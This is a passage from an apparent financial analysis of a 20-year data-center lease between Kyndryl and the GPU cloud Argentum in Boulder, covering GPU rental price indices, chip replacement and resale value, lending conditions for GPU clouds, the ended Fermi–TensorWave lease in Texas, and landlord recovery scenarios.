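Some of the difference comes from method. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, collects prices from large clouds, GPU clouds, marketplaces and brokers, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. It reduces each provider's prices to one figure per hour and takes a weighted average in which the largest clouds count most. It rejects implausible jumps and, if a provider's data go missing, carries the last price forward for a while. For the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of the previous generation, it also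 includes surveyed contract prices. These steps keep the index steady, but it can lag behind sudden changes, and a small GPU cloud may charge much less than the large clouds that dominate the average.

Average prices in completed deals can differ from advertised prices. In mid-October, H100s cost $2.74 an hour in a transaction index of GPU clouds and $3.53 in a sample of 36 advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Two indices can also reach similar prices after moving differently. In May, Ornn's H100 price jumped to about $3.20 and then fell to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose gently to $2.64, according to an unofficial guide, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*.

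S&P Global began publishing its own prices, Platts US GPU Compute, on 1 December. The series covers four Nvidia chips, including the B300, and gives separate prices for on-demand rentals and for cheaper ones that the provider can interrupt, according to 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*. S&P quotes each price per GPU-hour and per million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. If lenders and customers come to trust these prices, Argentum could use them in contracts whose rates move with the market. It would then earn more in a shortage but have more trouble covering its loan payments when rents fell.

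SemiAnalysis's H100 history gives some idea of what a customer would pay for a multi-year rental in Boulder, which none of these indices measures directly. In late 2023, its index averaged $6.62, while contracts, apparently for one-year terms, cost $2.65 to $3.30, or about 45% of the index. By March 2026, the index had fallen to $2.80 and contracts cost $2.00 to $2.70, or about 84% of the index. Applying those ratios to a B300 at $10.85 gives a contract price of about $4.88 to $9.11.

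The bottom of that range would leave Argentum only about $17 million a year after costs. The 2023 ratio is relevant because chips were also scarce then and short-term prices were high. Customers who expect a shortage to end may pay a high rate for the next month but refuse to pay it for the next five years.

### Four sets of chips in one lease

If Argentum replaces its chips every five years, it will need new ones around 2031, 2036 and 2041. Buying four sets at today's price would cost about $1.6 billion, two and a half times the full 20 years' rent. Argentum doesn't need all of that money now, but it has promised to pay for a building that is of little use to it without chips.

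Argentum's first lenders would be at risk for a much shorter time than Kyndryl. By the end of a five-year loan, they would have been repaid, but Argentum would still owe Kyndryl $473 million if the rent is level, or about $506 million if it rises 3% a year. Kyndryl therefore depends on lenders who have not yet committed and on customers who may not need GPUs until the 2030s.

Once Argentum had repaid the loan, its costs would fall to about $50 million a year and it could break even at $1.44 per GPU-hour, so it would not have to replace the B300s immediately. It could run them for another year or two while it waited for better loan terms or a cheaper generation of chips. But the old chips would take up power that newer ones could use to earn more.

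Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, Vera Rubin, may be more expensive. Morgan Stanley estimates that the parts for a rack of 72 Vera Rubin GPUs cost $7.8 million, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. That is about $108,000 per GPU, including its share of the rest of the rack, compared with $68,000 per GPU in Luxor's B300 servers. The GPUs alone cost 57% more than those in the equivalent B300-generation rack.

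Server prices are also rising for reasons unrelated to performance. Nvidia's largest customers have heard that many servers will cost over 15% more from early 2027 because memory has become more expensive, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026). The increase covers Vera Rubin and Grace Blackwell systems. Argentum may benefit if it has already bought its B300s, since rivals who buy later will have to charge higher rents to recover their costs. But it would be at a disadvantage in 2031 if it had to buy when prices were at their peak.

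It may take fewer of the more powerful chips to use 10 megawatts. If a Vera Rubin rack drew 200 kilowatts, the site could power 50 of them. Based on Morgan Stanley's estimate, the parts for those racks would cost $390 million, almost exactly the cost of the B300 cluster, and buyers would also pay Nvidia's and the server maker's profit. The racks would need liquid cooling, so switching to them might require building work that the current rent doesn't cover.

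### How the B300 compares with older chips

A customer doesn't really want GPU-hours. It wants tokens, so an old chip can keep earning money only if it produces them cheaply enough:

Cost per million tokens = price per GPU-hour ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

A fast chip is worth much less to a customer who can't keep it busy. Suppose a B300 costs $10.85 an hour and produces 5,000 tokens a second for many users at once. At full use, it would produce 18 million tokens an hour, at about 60 cents per million. If requests kept it busy only 30% of the time, the cost would rise to about $2 per million.

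SemiAnalysis tests this with a public benchmark called InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX. It runs the same models on different machines with varying numbers of simultaneous requests, and measures how many tokens each GPU produces and how quickly each user receives them. Serving more users at once usually produces more tokens per GPU but makes each user wait longer, so a fair comparison between chips has to be made at the same response speed.

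The largest published advantage is for a GB300 rack with 72 linked GPUs. Nvidia and SemiAnalysis reported up to 35 times lower cost per token and 50 times more output per megawatt than the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, according to AI Tech Connect's *The headline numbers, and the trap*. The test used agentic work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps.

Argentum's B300s probably won't match those results. "Up to" refers to the most favorable case, and much of the gain comes from the fast links between all 72 GPUs. In ordinary B300 servers, only eight GPUs share such links. TechInsights' *NVIDIA HGX B300 Benchmarking for AI Infrastructure* describes a test closer to the likely Boulder setup, with inference, training and other work run on one eight-GPU ASRock server. The test measured electricity at the wall, which includes the power used by fans and other parts as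 well as the GPUs. A tenant with a fixed 10 megawatts needs to know that total.

The chips' specifications suggest that the B300 has a smaller but still large advantage over the H100 in an eight-GPU server. To produce each token, a GPU must read a large part of the model from its memory. A B300 can read about 8 terabytes a second and an H100 about 3.35, so a B300 should be roughly 2.4 times as fast when memory speed is the bottleneck. It can be faster still with 4-bit numbers, which the H100's processors don't handle directly. It also has 288 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, so one B300 server can hold a model that would need two or more H100 servers.

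By that measure, the B300 is cheap to buy but expensive to rent. Luxor's median price for a B300 server is only 1.68 times the price of a new H100 server, but renting a B300 in late November cost three to four times as much as renting an H100 in October. Customers are evidently paying for scarcity as well as performance.

The H100's rental price also shows how much the shortage protects older chips. If everyone could rent as many GB300s as they wanted, and those chips really produced tokens at a thirty-fifth of the cost, an H100 would have to rent for about eight cents an hour to compete. It rents for $2.74 or more because new chips are hard to get and the performance gap is much smaller for many kinds of work. B300s in Boulder would lose some of that protection once Nvidia and its competitors could make enough newer chips.

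### How long GPUs keep their value

Sobko has said that GPUs are worth at least 25% of their original cost after five years. Critics, including the investor Michael Burry, argue that big technology companies overstate how long their chips will be useful. Sobko's claim is about resale value, while the critics are mainly concerned with how slowly companies depreciate chips in their accounts.

The assumed lifetime of the GPUs can determine whether Argentum reports a profit or a loss. If Boulder's GPUs rented for $5 an hour, Argentum would have about $125 million a year left after rent, electricity, staff and upkeep. Spreading the cluster's $391 million cost over six years would produce a yearly profit of about $60 million before interest, while spreading it over three would produce a yearly loss of about $6 million. Argentum would collect the same cash and owe its lenders payments on the same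 dates in both cases.

Resale prices currently support Sobko's view. Luxor's median asking price for a refurbished H100 server is $246,000, or 76% of the price of a new one. H100s first reached customers in 2022, so some of these servers may be three or four years old. A chip that lost the same amount of value each year and fell to 25% of its original price after five years would be worth 55% after three.

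But $246,000 is an asking price, and part of it covers repairs, a warranty and the dealer's profit. Argentum would get less if it sold hundreds of servers at once. Luxor also lists a bare board with eight new H100s for $179,000. A buyer could build a server around that board, which limits how much anyone should pay for a used machine. The H100 is also less than five years old, so its price isn't enough to determine what a five-year-old B300 will be worth.

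Rental prices give a more mixed picture. Contract prices for the H100 fell from $2.70–$3.40 an hour in early 2023 to $1.45–$1.95 in October 2025, a drop of about 44% at the midpoint. Prices recovered to $2.10–$2.70 by April 2026. A lender assessing the chip in October 2025 would have been much more pessimistic than one assessing it six months later.

Nvidia has said that customers are renewing multi-year Hopper contracts at twice the original price, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), an automatically generated summary of the company's November earnings call. That can't be typical of contracts from early 2023, because twice those prices would be well above the current market. It is more plausible for contracts signed when prices were lowest.

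Rental prices for older chips have done worse. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracked posted prices for 17 models from October 2024 to November 2026. The median fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest group, but rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 through 2023 and from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group. The last increase overstates how much any one chip's price rose, because B200s and B300s made up more of the listings as they came to market.

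Keeping paid-off B300s running in Boulder would cost Argentum $1.44 an hour, so it could cover that cost at a rental price of $1.60 but would lose money at $1.06. The B300s could therefore be useful for longer than five years, but they would leave little money to help buy their replacements.

At 25% of the original price, a buyer would pay about $17,000 per GPU. To recover that in three years with Boulder's running costs, the buyer would have to rent out each GPU for about $2.25 an hour, before any profit. H100s that are three or four years old rent for that much today, but the oldest chips in Sarı's survey rent for less than half as much.

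Even if Sobko is right, resale would help only moderately. Boulder's servers would bring in $85 million if they sold for 25% of their cost after five years. Discounted at 10%, that payment would lower the break-even price from $4.39 to $3.99. A fall in the rental price during the first five years would matter much more.

The B300's rental price could well fall close to Argentum's break-even price. SemiAnalysis's H100 index dropped 58% between late 2023 and March 2026. The same drop would take the B300 from $10.85 to about $4.59, barely above break-even. Even customers with long contracts would have good reason to renegotiate if they could rent the same chips elsewhere for less than half the price.

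### More demand at lower prices

So far this year, demand has pushed up GPU rents while token prices have fallen. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. According to DoNews, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the cost of tokens had fallen by nearly 60% since May and that this had increased the use of computing.

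When a resource becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total spending rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. After a 60% price cut, AI usage must grow to two and a half times its previous level to keep spending the same. Phillips reports that usage has surged but that growth in spending has slowed sharply, especially among the businesses that use AI most.

Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* combines the prices of leading commercial models and openly available ones into a single rate per million tokens. This rate can fall because customers switch to cheaper models, even if no company cuts its prices. For GPU owners, that switch can matter as much as a price cut, since smaller models need less computing per token.

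Argentum's likely customers face both falling token prices and rising GPU rents. An inference company whose token price fell by 60% while its GPU rent rose by 40% would need to produce three and a half times as many tokens per GPU-hour to keep the same ratio of income to rent. Better software and newer chips can provide some of that gain. If they don't provide enough, the company will either lose money or stop renting.

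GPU prices can also change much faster than Argentum's costs. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz found that Ornn's B200 price more than doubled in six weeks this spring, from $2.31 to $4.95. He linked the jumps to the release of new models. Ornn's December figure of $8.92 was nearly four times the price in early March. That increase makes the market look strong, but the March price was less than Boulder would need.

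There are some early signs that more chips are becoming available. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour and that Anthropic has been handing chips back. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups may have committed to more servers than they could use (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). General Compute, a GPU cloud, estimates that new US restrictions on serving Chinese customers may also return about a gigawatt of computing to the market, a hundred times Boulder's capacity. Its head did not expect an extreme glut, and Сизов reports that the main rental indices have stayed fairly steady.

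At the current B200 price, a cloud provider can recover the cost of a chip in about nine months, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). A B300 would take roughly as long, since $68,000 divided by $10.85 an hour is about 6,300 hours. Boulder would take longer because Argentum also has to pay for networking, the building and staff, and its chips won't be rented every hour. At late-November prices, it would need about 14 months, before interest. If those prices lasted even two years, Argentum could repay most or all of its chip debt early and be much better placed to buy the next set.

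中财网 also warns that chipmakers may soon supply more GPUs than data centers can install. Space with enough power would then become more valuable, so Kyndryl might easily find another tenant in Boulder if Argentum failed. Argentum would benefit from having a place to put its chips, but it would have to compete for customers with owners desperate to earn something from theirs.

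## What has happened to other GPU clouds and their landlords

Argentum will have to borrow for its first chips and probably again for each replacement, so Kyndryl's rent depends partly on how willing lenders are to finance GPU clouds. In 2026 they lent billions to GPU clouds with customers as financially strong as Microsoft, then became more cautious in the autumn. Landlords have had trouble too. In the best-documented case, a Texas lease between the developer Fermi and the GPU cloud TensorWave ended before the data center was built. If Argentum stopped paying after three years, Kyndryl could still collect about 70% of the $630 million by finding another tenant, even at a much lower rent.

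### How lenders judge a GPU cloud

A loan against GPUs usually goes to a special-purpose vehicle like the ones Argentum uses. The customer pays into an account that the lender controls. The lender takes its interest and part of the principal, and the GPU cloud gets what remains after running costs. If the payments stop, the lender can seize the chips and sell or rent them to someone else.

Nebius, a GPU cloud based in Amsterdam, borrowed $775 million this way in July. According to *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs* (Stanciuc, 2026), it pledged GPUs that were already running and the payments due from a customer with an investment-grade rating. The interest rate was 2.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight dollar loans, or about 6.8%. The loan runs until October 2030, and lenders offered considerably more than Nebius wanted. At that rate, Argentum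 would pay about $8 million a year less for the Boulder cluster than at 10%, which is about a quarter of its average rent.

Lambda, an American GPU cloud, borrowed about $1 billion in August to buy chips that Microsoft will lease. JPMorgan arranged the short-term loan, according to *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites a Bloomberg story. Two weeks earlier, Lambda had borrowed $917 million against a contract with Nvidia, which is also its investor and supplier. Stanciuc gives no interest rate for either loan, but says the lenders in the Microsoft deal were relying on Microsoft to keep paying rather than on Lambda's other revenue.

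A simple formula shows why the customer's credit matters so much:

Extra interest needed ≈ yearly chance of default × share of the loan lost in a default

If a lender would lose half its money when a customer failed, a customer with a 0.2% chance of failing each year would add 0.1 percentage points to the interest rate, while one with a 6% chance would add 3 points. The real difference could be larger, because an AI startup is most likely to fail when demand for AI computing is weak, which is also when seized GPUs are worth least. If the lender then lost 80% instead of half, the riskier customer would add 4.8 points.

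Feeley (2026) argues in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* that lenders now want every borrower to have a source of repayment that doesn't depend on the price of computing. Microsoft has one in its other businesses. Lambda probably doesn't have one by itself, and Argentum's customers, who reportedly lack investment-grade ratings, may not either.

### Why borrowing became harder in the autumn

Nebius borrowed much more in October, but for a much shorter time. Sriram reported that Citi had provided a $3.5 billion facility for data centers and GPUs. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) describes it as a 364-day bridge loan, meant to last until Nebius could borrow for longer. Buyers and sellers of riskier companies' bonds were waiting for the US midterm elections to pass. Because Nebius has to repay or replace the loan within a year, the loan is weaker evidence of lenders' confidence than the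 July loan, despite its size.

Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June but only $23 billion in September, according to Parekh. June was probably unusually busy, since the year's total had passed $400 billion by late August, an average of roughly $50 billion a month. September was less than half that average, although one month can be low because a few large borrowers wait.

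Lenders were also looking more closely at cash flow, construction deadlines and whether customers could get out of their contracts, according to *Banks are getting nervous about lending to data center operators* (Mark, 2026). The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Reuters report, says that banks tightened terms even where large technology companies guaranteed repayment, and that GPU clouds shelved planned bond sales. Both are secondhand accounts, not assessments by banks or rating agencies, but they are consistent with the fall in borrowing.

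Construction delays would be a fairly small risk at Boulder because the building already exists. A lack of customers is a bigger risk, since Argentum has not named any for the site.

Elon Musk made the bleakest prediction, writing on X on 25 October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. He expected "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 GPU clouds. Musk runs SpaceX, which competes with them for loans and customers. He contrasted them with SpaceX, citing its investment-grade rating and its income from rocket launches and Starlink, its satellite internet service. SpaceX had just secured $40 billion from an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo for chips.

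That loan supports part of Musk's argument, because it shows that lenders still had plenty of money for a borrower they trusted. But Nebius had raised $3.5 billion the week before, so GPU clouds could still raise money. Musk also gave no date and no estimate of how many would fail and how many would merge. The difference would matter to Kyndryl, because a stronger company that bought Argentum might keep the Boulder site and be more likely to pay the rent.

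Other investors had similar worries. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* discussed how many young GPU clouds the market and Nvidia could support.

GPU clouds do not generally lack customers. Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026, according to *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026). Gibson reports that GPU clouds are growing revenue at a record pace but spending far more cash than they bring in, so even one with a full order book needs to borrow for its next purchase.

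### The end of TensorWave's lease in Texas

Fermi is building a campus called Project Matador near Amarillo, Texas, with data centers and its own power plants. Rick Perry, a former governor of Texas and US energy secretary, founded the company with Toby Neugebauer in 2025. It has no revenue yet. According to Bisnow's *Rick Perry's Fermi Loses $150M In Construction Funding From Prospective Tenant*, Fermi was negotiating $4 billion of "nonrecourse" loans in late 2025. Lenders can recover such loans only from the project itself, so they care a great deal about who will pay the rent.

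Before TensorWave, Fermi had lost a prospective tenant with an investment-grade rating. The prospective tenant signed a non-binding letter of intent in September 2025 and later agreed to advance up to $150 million for construction, but Fermi told the SEC in December that it had drawn none of the money. The advance agreement ended on 11 December, according to Converge Digest's *Fermi faces market turbulence as first Project Matador tenant steps back*. Fermi's shares fell and investors sued. By mid-October 2026 the shares were worth $3.16, down from $25 a year earlier, according to ServerNews' *AMD поможет Fermi построить колоссальный ИИ-кампус Project Matador в Техасе* (2026).

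In August, TensorWave, which rents out chips made by Nvidia's rival AMD, agreed to become the tenant. It planned to start with 222 megawatts in the second half of 2027 and grow to 650. ServerNews put the deal's expected value at $6.5 billion over 15 years. If that amount covers only the first 222 megawatts, the average rent would be about $163 per kilowatt-month, slightly more than in the large GPU cloud leases signed in 2025.

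That was a big commitment for TensorWave, which had only 35 megawatts of capacity in November, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026). The deal needed a guarantor, and in September Fermi (2026) announced that the two companies had moved the closing date to 31 October while they continued to discuss a guaranty. In mid-October AMD, one of TensorWave's backers, agreed to provide credit support for the first phase, which should have made it easier for Fermi to borrow.

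About a month later, on 10 November, Fermi signed a letter of intent with an unnamed hyperscaler for about 600 megawatts, and it terminated TensorWave's lease the same week, according to *Fermi получила $200 млн вперёд* (ByteMaster, 2026). ByteMaster is an AI agent that writes for the site Eclibra, so its account needs some caution, but Baxtel's *Fermi America* also reports the new customer's payments.

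Fermi probably preferred a larger and richer customer, though the companies may also have failed to agree on the guarantee. TensorWave still seems to have customers. On 16 November it announced that it would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity for six years, more than twice what it had first agreed to rent from Fermi.

It isn't clear whether TensorWave paid Fermi anything when the lease ended. Most of the money Fermi expects comes from the new customer, which agreed to prepay $200 million and put another $15 million toward early construction. ByteMaster reports that the $200 million has arrived and that Fermi hopes to collect about $90 million more for steel and other materials it had already bought. But Fermi may have to return some of the advance if the two sides never sign a lease.

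Fermi also has little time, because Texas Tech University can end its land lease if Fermi has not signed a tenant for 200 megawatts by 31 December. The new letter of intent is not binding, so Fermi gave up a signed lease for a better prospect that could still fall through, as the first one did.

Kyndryl is in a much safer position. It has other income and a finished building, and Argentum has reportedly begun installing machines. The Texas case is more useful as a warning about announced contract values, because the $6.5 billion lease ended before the first rent was due.

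It is also weak evidence of how often tenants stop paying. A listed company such as Fermi has to disclose the loss of a major tenant, but a private landlord can keep quiet, and a tenant that pays on time rarely makes the news. The hardest test for a large GPU cloud lease comes when the tenant needs a second set of chips, and none of the five leases signed in 2025 and compared with Boulder earlier is old enough to have reached that point.

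Core Scientific's shareholders rejected a takeover by its tenant CoreWeave, but the company still hosts CoreWeave's GPUs, according to The Next Web's *Core Scientific pivots to AMD with 2.5GW AI data-centre pact*.

### What a landlord can ask for

A deposit is the simplest protection. A deposit of six months' level rent in Boulder would be $15.75 million, which Kyndryl could keep if Argentum stopped paying. With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the landlord on demand, even if the tenant has run out of money. Banks often require a young company to set aside cash for the full amount, and Argentum might prefer to use that cash to buy chips.

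Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for OpenAI's data center in Ohio, under certain conditions, according to Axios. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the charge of circular financing and said that "OpenAI will pay the lease". If OpenAI does pay, the guarantee will cost Nvidia nothing, and Nvidia will be the site's only chip supplier.

AMD has made a similar promise to Core Scientific, offering credit support if the GPU clouds renting 152 megawatts of Core Scientific's new capacity default. Chipmakers have a good reason to support these tenants, who buy their chips. But a chipmaker is not an ideal guarantor, because a fall in demand for AI could cause many tenants to default at once and would probably reduce the chipmaker's own sales too.

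Super Micro would be the obvious company to ask for a rent guarantee, because it backs Argentum and makes servers. Guaranteeing three years of rent would expose it to $94.5 million, nearly as much as its reported $100 million note.

Without a guarantee, Kyndryl would have a fairly weak claim in a bankruptcy. US law lets a bankrupt tenant give up a lease and limits the landlord's claim for future rent to one year's rent or 15% of the remaining term, whichever is larger, up to three years' rent. If Argentum failed after three years, 15% of the remaining 17 years would be about two and a half years' rent, or $80 million. Kyndryl would share whatever was left with other unsecured creditors. At ten cents on the dollar, it would receive $8 million. The limit might not apply if a court treated the agreement as a service contract instead of a lease.

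### If Argentum stopped paying after three years

The most valuable protection is probably the building itself, because Kyndryl could let it again. Suppose Argentum pays level rent for three years and then stops. The space stays empty for a year, and Kyndryl lets it for the remaining 16 years at 30% less:

3 × $31.5 million + 16 × $22.05 million = $447.3 million

With level payments, Kyndryl would lose about $183 million of the announced $630 million, leaving about $447 million. If both agreements had a 3% escalator and the new rent started 30% below what Argentum would then have owed, Kyndryl would receive almost the same total, about $445 million. At a 10% discount rate, the present value of the level payments at the start would fall from $268 million to $196 million.

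A 30% cut would bring the new rent to $184 per kilowatt-month, well below the $220 that Batson's forecast implies for the market by then. A collapse in AI demand could push the market rent much lower. The table assumes level rent throughout.

| After Argentum stops paying in year 3 | New rent per kW-month | Kyndryl's total over 20 years | Share of $630 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty for one year, then let at the forecast market rent | $220 | $517 million | 82% |
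| Empty for one year, then let at 30% less | $184 | $447 million | 71% |
| Empty for two years, then let at 30% less | $184 | $425 million | 68% |
| Empty for one year, then let at half the rent | $131 | $347 million | 55% |
| Never let again | None | $95 million | 15% |

The next tenant's rent matters more than a second empty year because that rent applies until the end of the term. A letter of credit for two years' rent, or $63 million, would cover the empty year and a little over three years of the 30% reduction. Kyndryl would save some staff costs while the space was empty, but it might have to pay a broker and adapt the room for the next tenant.

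The space might stay occupied, because Argentum's lenders might prefer to keep the cluster running in Boulder and pay Kyndryl themselves. If Argentum had borrowed the full $391 million for five years, it would still owe about $179 million after three. By Sobko's estimate of how well GPUs keep their value, the servers would then be worth about $187 million, so the lenders might recover less than they were owed after paying to remove and sell them. Keeping the cluster running would make sense as long as customers paid more than about $1.44 per GPU-hour, enough to cover the rent, electricity and staff. The lenders would no longer have a reason to pay Kyndryl once Argentum had repaid the loan, unless it had borrowed again for new chips.
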